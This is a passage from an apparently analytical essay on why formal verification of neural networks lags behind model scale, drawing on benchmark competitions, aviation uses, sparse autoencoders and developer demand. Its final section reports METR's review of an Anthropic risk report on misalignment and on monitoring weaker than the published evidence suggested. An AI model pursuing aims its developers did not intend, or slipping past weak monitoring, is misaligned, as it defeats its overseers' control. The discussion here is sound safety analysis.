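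Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the sample is biased because it includes only designs that researchers have already verified. A design released in 2023 cannot yet have a lag much longer than three years, so any recent design in the sample will appear to have been verified quickly. The trend in network size is easier to interpret. VGG16 was added to the competition in 2022 and was still the largest network there in 2026.

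### How much of it is computation

Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, so no method is likely to be fast on all of them. For his benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness tasks. The verifier still ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

Widening a network made this worse in one case. For changes of up to two colour steps on CIFAR-10, the wider of two networks classified 85.4 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, against 83.5 percent for the narrower one. But the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, and certified accuracy fell from 66.0 to 60.3 percent. For changes of up to eight steps, the share of timeouts stayed at 1.3 percent.

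Some very small networks are also hard to verify. One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only verifiers to prove any of the 68 properties that hold.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty too. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but its properties become harder to verify. It looks for ReLUs that never switch on or off within the allowed inputs and replaces them with ones that do. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always active, so its output is just z. The formula

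2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs switch at z = 2, so the verifier has to relax them or split into cases.

NP-completeness therefore explains less than people often suppose, because it reveals little about the networks that engineers choose to train. Certified training already produces networks that can be verified with little computation, though they are less accurate. A better version of the hardness explanation is that networks trained only for accuracy tend to have weights that make the known bounds too loose, particularly when thousands of inputs can vary. This is consistent with the results for small vision transformers, whose unsolved tasks can't be explained by size or a lack of attempts.

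### One graphics card

The competition runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen and colleagues list three options for 2025, unchanged in 2026: a machine with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, one with a 24-gigabyte card, or one with 64 cores and no graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used the 24-gigabyte card. The time limits for a benchmark's tasks are supposed to total at most six hours, so a proposer who wants to allow an hour per proof can submit only six tasks.

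These limits come from small budgets. The software company MathWorks and the verification firm Safe Intelligence paid for the computing in 2026. Ladner and colleagues say the cost has become high as more tools enter more benchmarks. They have published the evaluation software so that teams can test on their own machines. Even if every tool had used its full time on every task, the contest would have taken about 1,900 machine-hours.

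Better hardware has helped verification before. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, five running on CPUs and three on GPUs. On 2,500 robustness tasks for ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, the CPU verifiers settled 972 between them and the GPU verifiers settled 2,364. Nearly all of the difference came from counterexamples, as the number of proofs rose only from 26 to 102. On handwritten digits, proofs rose from 1,744 to 2,180. The two groups also used different algorithms, so hardware explains only part of the difference.

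More memory would do little for the cases in the table. GPT-2's smallest version needs about half a gigabyte at 32 bits per parameter, so a 24-gigabyte card could hold its weights nearly 50 times over. The vision transformers need less than a megabyte. Extra processors also help little once a verifier depends on splitting. If each further ReLU doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as many processors let the verifier split only about ten more ReLUs in the same time. A larger budget would probably settle many of Kaulen's unfinished tasks, but it would not tighten the bounds on dozens of attention layers.

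### Votes, points and publications

The tool developers decide which benchmarks count most. In 2025, a benchmark entered the competition's regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and a single vote was enough for the secondary, extended track. A team whose tool can't handle attention has a reason not to vote for a transformer benchmark. VGG16 and the vision transformers ended up in the extended track, along with seven other benchmarks.

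The same voting rule applied in 2026, and both benchmarks got enough votes from the teams to move up to the regular track. α,β-CROWN still solved about the same share of the vision transformer tasks as before. The voting rule may have slowed work on difficult networks, but it did not hide a capability that verifiers already had.

The scoring gives a weak incentive in the same direction. Every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, regardless of how many tasks it has or how large its networks are. In 2026 PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, solved 11 of 12 tasks on controllers with a few thousand parameters and 70 of 200 on the vision transformers. One more controller task would have earned it 8.3 points, about as much as 17 more vision transformer proofs. But 65 points were still available on the vision transformers and only those 8.3 on the controllers, so a team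 that expected a breakthrough on attention had good reason to try for it.

Outside the competition, researchers have more freedom to choose easy comparisons. König found that they usually tested new methods on a small number of benchmarks, often created for the purpose, and that they claimed the best performance for several methods without comparing them directly. Most of the networks classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures. Reusing a familiar benchmark is sensible because it makes a paper easier to compare with earlier ones, but a method can then look like progress without handling any new kind of network.

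In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues put the complaint more strongly: "Verified Models Are Not Real Models." They write that the competition's networks have a few hundred to a few million parameters, which overlooks VGG16, a larger network in the competition. They are right about the emphasis on simple designs and tasks. But machine learning as a whole also rewards scores on shared benchmarks, and its models still grew enormously, so the demand for comparable results is a poor explanation by itself. It would hold verification back only if the shared benchmarks stayed easy, and some have not. One benchmark uses traffic-sign recognition networks with up to 1.8 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of its 45 properties, and no tool proved any.

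### The people who use small networks

Many verification researchers would deny that they have fallen behind. Aircraft, cars and industrial machines use small networks because these are fast, fit on cheap hardware and need only a few measurements. The existence of larger chatbots does not make the verification of these networks outdated, just as the size of Windows does not make the proofs about Intel's arithmetic units outdated.

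Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark of this kind. Its three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and use a series of recent sensor readings to estimate how much working life a part such as a bearing has left. Maintenance crews could then replace the part when needed instead of on a fixed schedule.

The benchmark tests properties an engineer might ask for. Some limit how far the estimate may move when 2 to 16 readings are off by 5 to 40 percent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading changes steadily, or to stay within an expected range when the readings do. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 tasks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

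Regulation gives these users a reason to want proofs. Collins's engineers write that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning in April 2023. The agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models whose weights are frozen before approval. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that verification needs to be done only once unless the model changes.

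A separate competition covers networks that control machines. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks, each of which combines a controller with equations for the machine's movement. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The follower must keep a distance of at least

10 + 1.4v

where v is its own speed, for the next five seconds. At a speed of 30, that is 52. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a new command every tenth of a second. A proof must therefore carry the possible positions and speeds of both cars through 50 rounds of control, for every starting point in a set of ranges. Errors can build up at each round, so the task is harder than the size of the network suggests.

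Unlike the *Reluplex* proofs, another benchmark covers the flight that follows a collision-avoidance network's advice. It uses nine networks, each with about 1,900 parameters, that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The verifier has to account for how the pilot may respond and check whether the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This property is much closer to what passengers care about than the robustness of a photograph classifier.

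For these users the relevant lag may be close to zero, because they can design the network and its proof together. But their field is also unfinished. The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before, and only four tools took part. One of them, immrax, had to model the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analysed a slightly different system. Sasaki and colleagues also accept that current methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

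Aviation is starting to need larger networks as well. A second benchmark from Collins includes a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million free inputs, more than any other in the competition. Four tools settled all six of its tasks in 2026, each time by finding a counterexample. The defence of small networks is a good answer to the charge that the field is useless, but a weaker reason to choose this research in the hope of making language models safer, since success on a controller with five inputs has not carried over to those models.

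### A method that scaled in seven months

Sparse autoencoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability, moved to large models much faster than formal verification did. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic researchers in October 2023, reported results on a one-layer transformer. By May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* described applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling to customers.

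A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to describe another network's internal values as a combination of a few recognisable features. If x is the list of values at one point in the model, it learns the approximation

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f's. The penalty pushes most f's to zero, so only a few features remain for any given token. One feature might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers can increase it to see how the model's answers change.

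Researchers train the autoencoder on internal values recorded while the model processes a large amount of text, so they never have to reason about attention. A larger model requires more processors and more text, but no new mathematics for each operation and no splitting into cases. The approximation can also be useful even if it is poor in places. For Sonnet, the autoencoders left up to 35 percent of the variation in the recorded values unexplained.

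Researchers can therefore draw only weaker conclusions from this. They can report that a feature usually appears with a certain topic in the text they sampled, and that changing it had a certain effect in the cases they tried. They cannot conclude that the feature will respond to every prompt about that topic, or that the missing 35 percent contains nothing dangerous. A verifier would have to allow for the worst thing the missing part could do. That requirement kept the crosscoder method from giving useful bounds for a whole model, even a much smaller one.

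Anthropic also had the weights, the processors and a reason to care, so the speed might reflect demand from a developer. Two other cases suggest that the weaker claim mattered more. Randomized smoothing, which also gave up certainty about the original network, reached full-size photographs and ResNet-50 in 2019, using one graphics card per picture and without demand from a language model company. Within interpretability, researchers who want guarantees have stayed with small models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of scaling proofs and verifiers to modern transformers. These researchers share Anthropic's interest in a model's inner workings but, unlike Anthropic, need their results to hold for every input.

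### What developers ask for

No company that trains leading language models sponsored the 2025 or 2026 competition. Public research agencies and firms that sell engineering software or verification paid for most of the work. Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators and consumer organisations to require guarantees before companies may sell machine-learning systems, as they do for other safety-critical products. They also note that many companies keep their models closed, which prevents outsiders from verifying them.

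Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so closed weights cannot be the main obstacle. Developers have also worked on formal methods. DeepMind researchers did the 2018 work on training with intervals, and Anthropic helped produce the proofs about open-source libraries in October 2026. These companies seem willing to pay for proofs when they expect the proofs to be useful. Weak demand for certificates of language models may therefore be a result of the lag as well as a cause.

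Developers now base their safety cases mostly on evidence other than formal verification. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

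The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers need a better one. A faster verifier would not provide it, because nobody can write "not misaligned" as a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A certificate that GPT-2's next token stays the same when its input vectors change very slightly would not have changed METR's judgement about Claude. A developer can therefore take misalignment seriously and still reasonably spend little on such certificates.
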